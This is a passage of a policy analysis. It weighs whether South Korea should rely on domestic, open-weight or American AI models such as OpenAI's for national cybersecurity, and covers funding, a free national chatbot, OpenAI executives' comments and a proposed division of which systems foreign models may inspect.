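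Open-weight models are a third option, between a Korean model and an American service. Their developers publish the finished weights, so a Korean agency could download a model, run it on its own machines and keep all its data. Nobody could switch off a copy that Korea already had, although the developer could stop publishing new versions. Bae fears that China, whose developers currently release their models openly, will eventually stop doing so. Korean officials would also need to be confident that a foreign model had no hidden weaknesses before using it in a government system.

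Open-weight models set a useful minimum standard for the Naver project. If a free model finds more flaws than Naver's after the same training on Korean security data, it would give the government a better reserve. Park Jin-hyung reports calls for tests that compare the new model with commercial ones under identical conditions and count false alarms as well as discoveries. The February and July reviews would be good times for such a comparison.

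### The cost of catching up

Building a security model on existing Korean models is a much smaller undertaking than building a Korean equivalent of Mythos. Bae estimated in July that a Mythos equivalent would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, which would cost roughly 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). At the time, Korean developers were receiving government support equivalent to 500 to 735 processors, and Bae was still trying to persuade the finance authorities.

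By October the government was planning a separate programme for frontier AI, according to Lee Gyu-lee in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). The programme was to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won. The government was also continuing its older project to develop a national foundation model, and expected to choose two finalists in February. Lee reports that it was unclear how the government would divide the work between the two projects.

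The new programme looks affordable, since it would take about 3% of the government's 150 trillion won pledge for AI. But a frontier model requires more than hardware, and analysts told the South China Morning Post that Korea also lags in AI software and in experience with large-scale training. The leading companies will keep improving their models while Korea builds its first frontier model, so Korea would have to keep spending to stay near them.

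### The free national chatbot

The government's wider policy also favours Korean models. At a summit in San Francisco in July, President Lee promised every resident free use of a general chatbot and an agent for public services, both built on domestic models. In an article for the Korea Economic Institute of America, Henry Haggard (2026) writes in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* that the chatbot will have no usage limits and that no other country has attempted anything close. The ministry announced on 2 December that the services would launch on 15 December (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026).

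The chatbot's value for security is indirect. It could give Korean developers millions of users, whose feedback might otherwise go to foreign suppliers. It will not show whether Korean AI can protect a power grid, because helping someone with a tax form is very different from finding a flaw in an operating system.

Haggard also points out that Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services. This gap would matter whoever supplied the systems, because a Korean model can make bad decisions about Korean citizens as easily as an American one. Domestic ownership only makes it easier for the government to demand changes.

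The government still supports working with American companies. At the same summit, Lee's office announced partnerships between US and Korean companies on chip supply and production worth $950 billion over five years. Lee wants Korea's memory chips to make it an irreplaceable part of the AI supply chain. In theory this gives Seoul some leverage, because American AI companies would suffer without Korean memory. But Korea was already a leading supplier in June, and this did not spare it from the American order. A threat to withhold memory exports would also not be very convincing, because they are so important to Korea's economy.

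### OpenAI's reply

Kim Kyoung-hoon of OpenAI's Korean office said in September that the government's support for domestic AI did not threaten his company. He said Korea needed both Korean and foreign models, and the market was young enough for them to grow together. He added that public investment would also help OpenAI by developing suppliers and skilled staff, Kim Mi-jeong reported for ZDNet Korea. Others in the industry thought free or cheap Korean services might slow ChatGPT's growth.

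Kim is probably right that there is room for several suppliers, although he had little to gain from criticising a policy the president supports. His answer is about sales, though, and Korean officials who worry about losing access need a different assurance. OpenAI can promise to keep serving its Korean customers unless an American export order forbids it.

In November another OpenAI executive, Lee Sang-hyun, its head of public affairs for the Asia-Pacific region, argued that companies that use a new technology gain more from it than those that create it. He contrasted Netscape, whose web browser led the first wave of the internet before the company disappeared, with Google, which built a lasting business on top of browsers, according to Bang Eun-ju (방은주, 2026), in *이상현 오픈AI 아태 총괄*. The argument is quite strong for industry, which Lee was talking about, but weaker for security, because a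 user gains only while the technology remains available. Google later built its own browser, so that its business depended less on other companies' browsers.

### Speed against control

The best argument for foreign models is that attackers will target Korea before its domestic model is ready. A few months' difference in age between models can matter a great deal. In the British test in December, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time, while a model from July failed. A defender with the older model could have missed routes that an attacker with the newer one would find. If Korean agencies used only domestic models, they would have to accept a similar gap until at least mid-2027, and probably longer.

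Foreign security companies already use the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their products and check for flaws, while Korean companies have struggled to get equal access. Refusing American models would leave Korea's security industry further behind. Some Korean customers would probably then buy protection from its foreign competitors, so they would still depend on American AI but know less about how it worked.

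An agency that relies on a foreign model may let its own skills decline. If KISA's staff stopped checking code themselves because the model did it faster, they would be less able to cope after losing access to it. A customer with no alternative is also in a poor position to bargain with OpenAI over price, and even a mediocre Korean model would improve that position.

Concern about data security is the hardest objection to answer with better technology. Park Jin-hyung reports that public bodies and some companies already limit their use of foreign AI because they fear sending sensitive security data abroad. Even with local processing, Korean agencies would have to trust an American company with code from their own systems, some of which they should probably never share.

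### A limited role for foreign models

Korea can largely reconcile OpenAI's two positions by controlling what it uses the models for. If an agency uses a foreign model to find flaws in code and suggest repairs, and Washington cuts off access, the agency keeps the repairs it has already made and loses only future discoveries. But if the model is watching a live network and blocking attacks, the network immediately loses part of its protection. GTAC mostly offers help with finding and repairing flaws, so an interruption like June's would be a nuisance rather than an emergency, provided that KISA does not gradually give the model a larger role.

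The sensitivity of the system matters as well. A reasonable division might look like this.

| System | Work for a foreign model | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Finding flaws and drafting repairs | Protect the list of unrepaired flaws |
| Ordinary government services | The same, on a copy of the code | Get written confirmation of where the model runs |
| Power, telecommunications and finance | Checking selected code in a test environment | Remove passwords and network plans; keep another tool ready |
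| Military and intelligence networks | None | Use Korean or downloaded models on isolated machines |

Open-source software is the easiest case because anyone can already read the code, so a foreign company would learn little except which flaws Korea had found but not yet fixed. The last row follows OpenAI's advice in the blueprint. The domestic model would be most valuable there, even if it were clearly worse than OpenAI's, because the realistic alternative is to use no frontier model at all.

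The middle rows are harder to classify. A telecommunications network is privately owned, but an attack on it could disable emergency calls and military communications. The blueprint has no definition of national security that would settle such cases, so the Korean government will have to decide them itself. It could start by considering the damage that a leak or sudden loss of access would cause, which matters more than whether a ministry or a company owns the system.

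KISA could also rehearse losing access to OpenAI's model by switching it off for a few weeks, running the same inspections with other tools and counting what those tools missed. This would cost little compared with 4.7 trillion won, and would give the government an estimate of how much it depends on OpenAI before the US government or OpenAI could cut off access for real.
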